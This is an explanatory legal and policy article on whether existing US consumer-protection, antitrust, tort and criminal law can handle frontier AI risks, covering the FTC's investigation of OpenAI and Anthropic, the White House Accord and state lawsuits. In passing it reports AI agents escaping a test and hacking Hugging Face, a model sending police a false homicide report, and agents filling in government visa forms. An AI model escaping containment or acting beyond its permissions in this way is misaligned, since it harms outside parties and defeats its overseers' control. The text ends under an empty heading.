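# Whether existing consumer-protection and antitrust law can handle the risks of frontier AI

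## The dispute and the laws it turns on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, which in 2026 are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the United States, these companies are subject to the same general law as any other business. Congress has passed no safety statute specifically for them, so when one of their systems hurts someone, a court or an agency must apply rules that legislators and judges made for cars, drugs, advertising and railway monopolies. Lawyers have argued for years about whether those rules are adequate, and in September 2026 the argument became political.

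The AI companies started the dispute. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) had escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and more such disclosures followed. Over the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists his proposals: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards and limits among the frontier companies of democratic countries, and, hardest of all, some arrangement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may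 be breaking antitrust law, so the plan came with a request for a waiver.

Lina Khan responded that Sunday. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, from 2021 to 2025, and now teaches law at Columbia. In a post that The Tribune reported, she wrote that enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products, and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Two weeks later, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and Khan expanded her post into an opinion article for The New York Times. She complained in the article that much of the executives' commentary suggests they operate in a legal vacuum.

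### Three bodies of law

Consumer-protection law consists of federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and public agencies do most of the enforcement. The main federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and, separately, unfair methods of competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and private citizens cannot sue under it. State attorneys general enforce similar state statutes.

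Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. A company that advertises a model as safe while its own tests show otherwise faces liability under almost any version of the law. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Khan thinks a company can violate this standard by releasing AI tools without adequate means of detecting and stopping misbehaving agents.

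Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has read the unfairness test narrowly in the past. He dissented in 2024 when the agency settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the agency stretches its authority when it penalises the maker of a general-purpose tool because third parties could use it to deceive people. The 2026 break-ins look like a better case for the agency than Rytr, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

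Timing is a weakness of consumer-protection law, especially in the states. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) examined AI in housing, hiring, insurance and lending and found that general state statutes typically apply only after harm has occurred. These statutes do not require anyone to audit a system or assess its effects, so enforcers may be unable to act until someone suffers a harm that the statute recognises. The FTC has some room to act earlier because the federal test also covers conduct that is "likely to cause" harm.

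The remedies a court can order matter here as much as which conduct is illegal. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurs. It can also impose a civil penalty, a fine that a government seeks in civil court, but the FTC can generally seek one only when a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. Individuals can be held liable too, and Khan points out that under her the FTC did this to chief executives who were personally responsible for poor data security.

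Antitrust law forbids monopolization and agreements that restrain competition. The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all bring cases, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. A court can strike down an agreement, block a merger or break up a company. Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown by AI companies, and Khan wants enforcers to use it against them, starting with the partnerships and cross-investments that tie them to one another.

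Antitrust law was never a safety law, though. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic antitrust statute, requires proof of an agreement, as Brennen and colleagues note, so a company that recklessly releases a dangerous model on its own has not broken it. Khan relies instead on the ban on unfair methods of competition, which a single company can violate. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports that she cited FTC v. Keppel, a 1934 Supreme Court decision against competition that leaves rivals a choice between losing business and copying a practice they think immoral. She would apply it to AI developers who behave dangerously knowing that rivals may feel compelled to do the same, which closely matches the race that Amodei says he fears. But Keppel concerned penny candy sold to children in packets with an element of gambling, and a judge would have to extend it a long way to cover the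 pace of AI research.

Tort law is judge-made law under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. In Townhall's *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026), Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), research director of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, gives the standard example of a company that pays your medical bills and lost wages after its truck hits you. Usually the injured person must prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. For a few activities the law imposes strict liability, under which the defendant pays even after taking reasonable care. The editorial reprinted as DT Next's *Product liability* gives the example of a pet tiger, whose owner is liable if it bites a neighbour, however well the owner trained it.

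Product liability law makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, and in American courts it draws on both standards. Whether software counts as a "product" is not fully settled. In Europe, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, a European Union statute treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026.

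A successful tort suit usually results in compensation. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. To sue, a person needs standing, meaning an injury of their own that has happened or is about to happen. Someone who fears that next year's model will be dangerous does not normally have standing.

Criminal law backs up all three, and Khan invokes it too. Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security scholar at Harvard, told CNN that holding AI firms to account was "pretty basic criminal law", according to Common Dreams. Zweifel-Keegan is more doubtful and thinks the hacking statutes may cover less than consumer-protection law does.

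### Ordinary, catastrophic and existential harm

People on each side of this dispute often have different harms in mind, and a law that handles ordinary harms may be useless for existential ones. An ordinary harm, such as a hacked database or a death after a chatbot's bad advice, injures identifiable people or businesses and leaves the company that caused it able to pay. A catastrophic harm is mass death or very large damage after which courts and governments still function. An existential harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, after which no one could be compensated.

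Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* argues for concentrating on less extreme harms, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls, falsifying a drug trial or scrambling a bank's records. It expects plenty of room for state prosecutions and civil suits over such harms. It also claims that each is millions or even billions of times more likely than extinction, but offers no calculation. The argument doesn't depend on that figure, because these harms have victims, evidence and a solvent defendant, and courts deal with such cases every day.

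At the other end, the threat of a lawsuit loses its force. In September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. If he is right about the stakes, no courts would be left to make the company pay afterwards. Existing law could still address such a risk, but only indirectly. It could punish small failures that share a cause with large ones, on the theory that a company that pays heavily for an escaped test agent will contain its agents better, or a court could order a company to stop.

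Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and long-time antitrust campaigner, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that capital markets offer a further route because they will not fund products that carry high liability. On her account, a company going public must disclose material risks, investors will avoid a product that might destroy civilisation, and so the company will not build it. This mechanism is attractive because it would work before any harm occurs, but the prediction is hard to reconcile with events in 2026. Amodei had been warning for years about loss of control and bioterrorism, and investors kept sending money. Either they did not believe him, or they judged that they would never have to pay for the harm.

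### Who holds which view

Khan argues that enforcers already have enough authority to act on AI today and should not wait for the debate about new rules, but she also thinks new laws are needed. Headlines tend to report only the first point. Wright's article in Gizmodo, under a headline saying that no new laws are needed to prosecute AI chiefs, presents her as asking why anyone should create something novel "when an existing solution will work just fine". Her own newspaper article says that "Congress will need to legislate" and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, breaking up the AI giants, and independent supervision. In the radio interview published as WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, she compared such oversight to the way officials monitor risk inside banks and to the tests that a drug must pass before sale. Asked there whether lawsuits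 might take too long, she conceded that they could.

She also doubts that the federal government will use it. The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating AI companies, but Khan advised taking the news "with a huge grain of salt" because its chair has said that the president decides what the agency does (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Ferguson had told senators in April that the White House had not tried to steer his cases. He was then one of two commissioners on the five-seat commission, after Trump fired the Democrats (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Khan therefore puts much of her hope in state attorneys general.

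Teachout's view is similar, though she is somewhat more attached to existing law. She wants to "radically strengthen" it by giving private citizens more rights to sue and whistleblowers better protection, and to pass safety laws as well. She objects to trading one for the other, because if a single federal regulator replaced fifty attorneys general and thousands of potential plaintiffs, the companies would have only one office to capture.

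Like Khan, Ferguson thinks the country should use its existing legal tools. But at the April hearing he said the FTC must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" and called early, comprehensive regulation on the European model a recipe for killing innovation. He also rejects the idea that AI agents have gone rogue. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he says audit trails showed the agents in these incidents carrying out instructions, so the developers who gave those instructions are responsible. Whether or not that describes the agents accurately, the position is useful to an enforcer because it denies companies the defence that nobody was in control. President Trump also favoured relying on existing law, calling fears of superintelligence a hoax and saying the government could look for bad conduct "very easily, with our already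 existing Criminal and Civil Justice System".

A third camp wants liability in place of regulation. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they liked and stop asking for permission. In the post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he says the companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish companies for unpredictable models anyway. Glock makes a similar argument. He wants companies to pay for actual harm, such as knocking out a power plant, and to spend no effort on satisfying a body of supposed experts. He accepts that there is no tort case without damages, which means his proposal does not address near misses.

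On 17 September, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) criticized Sacks, the investor Joe Lonsdale, and a wider trend on the "technolibertarian right" of treating liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus supports liability but argues that it is no reason to reject regulation. Aviation, for example, has both. He had debated the same point in 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked him at a hearing why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley questioned whether that was slower than Congress, which is still a fair question. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

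Gabriel Weil, a law professor, starts from the same tort law as Glock but finds it too weak. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that the prospect of liability should in theory make a company take the right amount of precaution, and that the present system probably does not do this but could with "some tweaks". Destroying the world would be far worse for the world than for the company that did it, and he would close that gap mainly with punitive damages.

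The remaining answer is licensing, a rule that forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. Khan's comparison with drug testing leans this way. Anthropic does too, more cautiously, in a published policy arguing that government should have the power to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that pose significant risks. Amodei's September essay, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), proposes principles for legislation. People from Sacks to Teachout are suspicious because the industry is asking for this. Both fear that official approval would protect companies from lawsuits.

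### Shavell's four conditions

Many of these disagreements are older than AI. In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should rely on rules that apply before one. Either can make people careful, and he argued that four conditions determine which does it better.

Whether liability or regulation works better depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which makes sense if it understands its activity better than officials do. AI developers have the models and logs, and employ most of the people who can interpret them, which seems to favour liability. Amodei's warning weakens that case, since he says progress could outrun the understanding of developers as well as regulators. But LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI,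 holds that liability is indispensable because experts disagree wildly about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle on a view of the danger before writing a rule, whereas a court can wait and see what happened. This is an advantage unless the harm is so severe that no court is left to hear the case.

Another question is whether the injurer can pay. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court could award, and the threat of a suit then deters it too little. A firm worth fifty billion dollars loses the same fifty billion whether its accident costs that much or ten times as much. The large AI companies could pay for ordinary harms, but no company could pay for catastrophic ones.

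Shavell also asked whether the injurer would be sued. Companies escape suits when the damage spreads thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to its source. A hack often leaves a trail that makes it easier to trace, but victims can have reasons not to sue. Khan doubts that Hugging Face will sue OpenAI now that Nvidia, a chipmaker that profits from OpenAI's growth, has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

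The last condition is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only after someone gets hurt, while inspectors are paid every year and visit careful firms as well as careless ones. In an industry with thousands of small firms, this is a strong reason to prefer lawsuits. Frontier AI has only a handful of firms, which are very rich, and inspecting them would cost little compared with what they spend on computers.

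Shavell thought that knowledge and cost generally favour liability, while the risk that those responsible cannot pay or will not be sued favours regulation. Because these factors point in different directions for most dangerous activities, he recommended using liability and regulation together. He also thought that obeying the regulations should not automatically free a company from liability for the harm it does. On that view, Sacks's fear of an approval process that "supersedes product liability" is a good objection to one way of drafting the statute, but Congress could require approval and leave the right to sue unchanged.

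## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The most direct test of Khan's argument is taking place at the FTC, her former agency. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covers the whole industry, and CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* describes it as the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents. Congress gave the agency no new power for the investigation, so its lawyers will have to present whatever they find as a deceptive or unfair practice.

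### What the FTC has asked for

The FTC took early steps in its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, a person with knowledge of the inquiry told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express. The agency had also looked at OpenAI in 2023, while Khan was chair, when it sent the company a 20-page letter asking how it handled personal data and developed its models. No public case followed, which is some reason not to expect a quick result this time.

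On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that the agency can issue before it decides whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more. The FTC would need these kinds of documents for a Section 5 case. Marketing materials and privacy policies show what a company told the public, while incident reports and records of safeguards show whether those statements were true and who was harmed.

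Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The demand came on the day Anthropic pitched investors on one of the largest share offerings in history, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The company warned those investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Teachout's argument about capital markets relies on this kind of disclosure, though companies going public usually list even remote risks. As of 4 November the FTC had not said which executives must testify or when, and had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). No further step had become public by early December.

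The FTC also plans to question METR, a research group that both companies used to analyse the incidents. METR is more likely to be a witness than a subject of the investigation, although Zweifel-Keegan lists it as a subject. It is a nonprofit, and Section 5 generally covers only organisations that operate for profit. Its staff may know things about the incidents that the companies left out of their public accounts.

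### A safety promise that a company breaks

Suppose a company publishes a policy promising to test every new model for dangerous hacking ability and to hold back any that fails, then releases one that failed. Under the FTC's 1983 standard, a practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

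The company made its safety promise in writing, and its own test results show that the promise was false. The FTC would find it harder to show that the promise was material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. The agency presumes that express claims are material and takes safety claims especially seriously, but it developed that approach for dangers to the buyer. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft letters may not care whether the developer tested it for hacking. A bank about to give an AI agent access to its systems would care, so the FTC would have a stronger case if it relied on business customers.

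Privacy policies are the best precedent. Hardly anyone reads them, yet for more than two decades the FTC has charged companies with deception for breaking them. The precedent is weak, however, because nearly all of these companies settled, so judges have seldom had to decide whether a promise that few customers read can be material.

The wording of safety promises may cause the FTC more trouble than materiality. "We take safety seriously" is what lawyers call puffery, a boast so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. More careful policies often leave the company to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable. If a company promised only to do what it thought reasonable, the FTC would have to prove that the company did not think its actions were reasonable. A promise that includes a number, a date or a named test is much easier to enforce.

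Even if the FTC won a deception case outright, the company could comply without running the tests it had claimed to run. Deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, so the company could correct it by removing the claim instead of running the tests.

A deception claim fits badly when the victims are outsiders, as Hugging Face was, because OpenAI's marketing did not mislead them. The FTC could instead sue on behalf of OpenAI's customers and use the break-in as evidence that a claim about containment was false, but a company that had made no such claim would not be liable on that basis. In September, Ferguson said that the agency's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers, The Straits Times reported. The facts may support such a case, since Infobae cites reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to give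 notice of some incidents. But the violation would be the failure to disclose a break-in, so the break-in itself could go unpunished.

### Harm to people who never used the product

The FTC can charge a company with unfair practices even if the company made no promises to consumers. In the late 1970s the agency tried to restrict television advertising to children as unfair, and Congress responded by cutting back its powers. The FTC narrowed its definition of unfairness in 1980, and Congress wrote the definition into the statute in 1994 as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Public policy can support a finding of unfairness but cannot be its main basis. The FTC therefore could not condemn the race to build stronger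 AI on the ground that it is bad for the country, and would have to show that it injures consumers or is likely to.

If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the systems of a company that never used it, the injury can be substantial, because the FTC counts the cost of cleaning up after a breach and small losses suffered by many people. It is less clear whether the victims are "consumers", though they need not be customers. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), a website let users create cheques without verifying that they owned the bank accounts. Fraudsters took money from strangers' accounts, and a federal appeals court held the website liable for unfairness though the victims had never dealt with it.

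The agency has also long treated small businesses as consumers, usually when someone cheats them in a sale. A hacked company that bought nothing fits that practice less well, and the FTC would have a stronger case for harm to the individuals whose data the company held. Some of the other 2026 incidents would be even harder to treat as consumer injuries. According to Infobae, an Anthropic model sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. A police department that loses time to a false report is injured, but it would not ordinarily be considered a consumer.

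The FTC should be able to show causation. When hackers stole guests' card details from the Wyndham hotel chain, Wyndham argued that the criminals had caused the injury. In 2015 an appeals court let the FTC's case go ahead, because a company can be responsible for a foreseeable crime that its weak security made possible. An AI developer is in a worse position than Wyndham because its own software carried out the intrusion.

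Of the elements, outsiders can most easily show that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Customers who dislike a product can go elsewhere, but people who never used it have no such choice. A developer might argue that the victims should have had better security, but that argument is weak when their records were on someone else's server.

Most of the argument would be about the benefits of the practice, which depend on how each side describes it. If the practice is developing frontier AI, the benefits are enormous and the FTC loses. If it is running hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet, the benefit is whatever time and money the company saved by not isolating them. The narrower description seems right, because the FTC would be objecting only to the missing precaution. It would also let the agency win without deciding whether the model should exist.

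Whether the FTC can act on the largest risks depends on the words "likely to cause" in the statute. In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia whose patient records had leaked, reasoning that a practice can be unfair when the potential injury is large, even if the probability is low. On that reading, the agency could act against a model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe. Later that year a federal appeals court put the FTC's order on hold and rejected the reading, saying that "likely" does not include things that are unlikely. The court's final decision in 2018 rested on a different point and left the question open. If the court's first view prevails, unfairness law does not cover a small chance of a very large disaster, which is how many people who worry about frontier AI describe the danger.

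### Voluntary promises and the White House Accord

Because deception depends on what a company tells the public, a company that says little about safety faces less risk from the FTC. If two developers run the same careless tests but only one has published detailed limits on what it would do, only that one has deceived anyone. A company also avoids deception if it withdraws a promise publicly before changing its conduct, because its public statements remain true throughout.

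There is a narrow exception. In the 1980s the pest-control company Orkin raised its fees on more than 200,000 customers whose contracts had fixed the price for life. The FTC called this unfair, and an appeals court agreed in 1988. Orkin's customers had already paid for the promise, but most subscribers to an AI service pay by the month and can cancel, so they lose much less if a developer drops a safety commitment.

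The most important voluntary promises now in place are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to check independently. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

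The Accord is not a law, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce the commitments in it, and there is a precedent. From 2000, American companies could handle Europeans' personal data if they publicly declared that they followed the Safe Harbor privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC charged companies with deception when their declarations were false. The Accord's signatories speak of building "trust with customers and the public", which makes it difficult for them to object that they made their promises to the president and not to their customers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

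On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. A board committee "will aim to" meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

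Some of these promises are much easier to enforce than others. A company either has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve or has not, and if it falsely claims to have done so, it has deceived the public. But a company that said only that it aims to hold a meeting can miss the date without having said anything untrue. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord neither creates an official auditor nor specifies a testing method, and the January minimum standards will be the companies' own. So the FTC could catch a company that hires no auditor, but it would struggle against one that hires a lenient auditor and shows it little.

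The promise about hacking is the most useful one. The companies made it after the July break-ins, but it would apply to a similar escape in 2027. The companies would say that they had promised to put controls in place and that controls sometimes fail. The FTC would then need internal records showing that the controls were never serious, and it requested this kind of evidence in its October subpoenas. The FTC could not hold Microsoft or Amazon to the Accord because neither company signed it.

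### What the FTC could win

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company usually admits nothing and accepts binding terms, often for 20 years. An order can require a safety programme, regular outside assessments and reports to the agency. Consent orders are probably the FTC's best tool for frontier AI, because they let the agency supervise a company's future conduct after a fairly small incident.

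However, FTC orders have to be specific because of a 2018 ruling in the LabMD case. An appeals court threw out an order requiring the laboratory to set up a reasonable data security programme, because the order prohibited no particular act and gave a judge no clear way to tell whether LabMD was obeying. The FTC has written more detailed orders since, but detail is difficult to supply in AI safety. An order to contain models adequately would have the same defect as LabMD's, while an order to keep test machines off the internet would be enforceable but could be out of date within a year. The internal standards due in January may help, because the FTC could copy a company's own standards into an order against it.

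The agency can also demand that a company delete data, or models trained on that data. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app, agreed to destroy face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. This is a powerful threat, because deleting a frontier model would cost its owner far more than any likely fine. But these orders rest on the theory that a company should not keep what it made from data it had no right to use, which does not cover a model that is dangerous for other reasons. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid is closer to that situation. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain's use of facial recognition was unfair after the system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, and Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years. Because both companies settled, no judge had to decide whether the agency could have won these terms at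 trial.

To act quickly, the FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. In theory, this is the most important remedy for catastrophic harm, because a judge could stop a release before anyone gets hurt. But in FTC v. Shire ViroPharma (2019), an appeals court held that the agency could not sue over conduct that had ended years earlier merely because it might happen again. Companies that have already changed their testing procedures would cite that case, and the FTC would have to show that the unsafe practice continues or is about to resume.

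The FTC is weakest at recovering money. For decades it used its power to seek injunctions to make defendants give back what they had taken. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this power does not let the agency seek money, and reversed a judgment of about $1.3 billion against a payday-lending business. The FTC can still ask a court to compensate consumers after winning an order through its own administrative process. But this route is slower, and the agency must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is rarely true of careless containment of an AI agent.

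The FTC normally cannot seek civil penalties for a company's first violation unless the company broke an existing rule or order, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's blog post *What can you buy for $51,744* explains. The agency can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else, but it has no such case on AI safety. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) includes telemarketing and "Made in USA" labeling rules among its examples of rules that carry penalties, but no FTC rule covers the safety of frontier models.

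The maximum civil penalty has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without the necessary price data (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If a company broke an order for a year and a court counted each day once, the maximum would be about $19.4 million, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. If the court counted each of a million affected customers, the maximum would be $53 billion. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a privacy order it had accepted in 2012, so a second offence can be expensive. A first offence under Section 5 alone usually carries no penalty, however large the harm, which is a serious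 limit if the first offence is catastrophic.

The FTC could change this by writing a rule, since a company that knowingly breaks a rule faces penalties straight away. In September, the day before Ferguson spoke about AI agents, the agency asked for public comment on a possible rule against fraudulent advertising on online platforms, and he said the rules there should be "hyper-clear". He has proposed nothing similar for frontier AI.

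The European Union is in a different position because its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to limit risk, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales for breaching these duties, even if it has violated no earlier order and broken no promise. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Act has exemptions for research, and the companies may well argue that these cover escapes from internal tests, but Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

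### Ferguson's two positions

Ferguson's record is a problem for any unfairness case that he brings. In 2024 he dissented in the case against Rytr, an AI tool that could write fake reviews, and his dissent became the agency's position once he was chair. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, the FTC had vacated the Rytr order by the end of 2025, concluding that the original action did not meet the requirements of Section 5 and placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In early 2025 Ferguson also objected to what he saw as speculation by FTC staff about how partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies might affect competition.

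By September 2026, Ferguson was holding developers responsible for their agents. The Straits Times reports that he compared an agent to a tool, and said that when a tool does what a person told it to do, nobody asks how to deal with the tool. This is compatible with his earlier position on Rytr, because in both cases he holds the person who gives the instruction responsible. He blamed Rytr's customers because they decided to write fake reviews, and he blames the AI companies because they ran their own tests.

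This principle leaves out an important case. Suppose a customer asks an agent to collect some public data, and the agent breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to get it. The customer did not ask for a break-in and could not have foreseen one, and the developer gave no instruction. Even if the audit trails show, as Ferguson says, that this year's agents followed instructions, a developer who tells a model to pass a hacking test has not told it to attack Hugging Face.

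Courts in unfairness cases have not required that a company instruct anyone to cause the harm. Neovi and Wyndham did not tell anyone to steal, but they were exposed to liability because they could have foreseen the theft and failed to guard against it. That theory is a much better basis for a case against an AI developer than the comparison with a tool, and it would also cover the customer's agent. But it is close to the reasoning Ferguson rejected in Rytr, where the FTC's majority blamed a company for supplying something that others could foreseeably misuse. He could distinguish the cases, since the 2026 break-ins did real damage and his dissent stressed the need to prove injury, but defence lawyers will still quote the dissent.

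His emphasis on audit trails may have an effect even without a lawsuit. Zweifel-Keegan thinks it creates an unofficial federal standard requiring tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would also help private plaintiffs and insurers.

### Who controls the agency

Khan's doubts about whether the FTC will act on its own judgment have a firmer legal basis than they had a year ago. When Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, he wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", as NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports. The statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The Congressional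 Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent on which the FTC's independence had rested. The FTC now has two members, both Republicans, and Trump has nominated a third, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*.

Political control could distort the investigation in either direction. Trump wrote in September that he would "only encourage AI", and he can tell the FTC to drop the matter. He could also use the investigation against a company he dislikes. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm the warning. The evidence for this is thin, because the FTC says that people at other AI companies received similar demands.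 Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that settled the Accord's deadlines with the companies, so if a company misses a deadline, he will have to decide whether to prosecute it for breaking a promise he helped arrange.

A later commission can also cancel an order. The Rytr order lasted about a year before a commission with different members cancelled it. A frontier developer that accepted 20 years of supervision in 2027 could reasonably hope for a friendlier commission long before the term ran out, and would have less reason to build its business around the order.

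State attorneys general also enforce consumer-protection law, and the president cannot dismiss them. Many state consumer-protection statutes allow civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 of the FTC Act does not. State and federal enforcers often work together. In October, the FTC and 20 states sued the retailer Dollar General over its pricing in a complaint with 29 claims (Arnold & Porter, *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries*, 2026). If the FTC dropped out of such a case, the states could continue without it.

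Most state consumer-protection offices are small, and state courts would have to settle the same questions about who counts as a consumer and which promises are material. They might reach 50 different answers. Still, eight states sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT on 14 October, the day the federal subpoenas went out.

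## The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Each state filed its own suit in its own courts, and all eight allege that OpenAI broke consumer-protection law by telling the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise.

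Florida had already sued in June. Texas followed on 23 October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported, and California sued in November over the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, bringing the total to at least eleven state suits. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, called it "foolish" to wait, because members of Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and most had not received even a committee vote.

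### What the states allege

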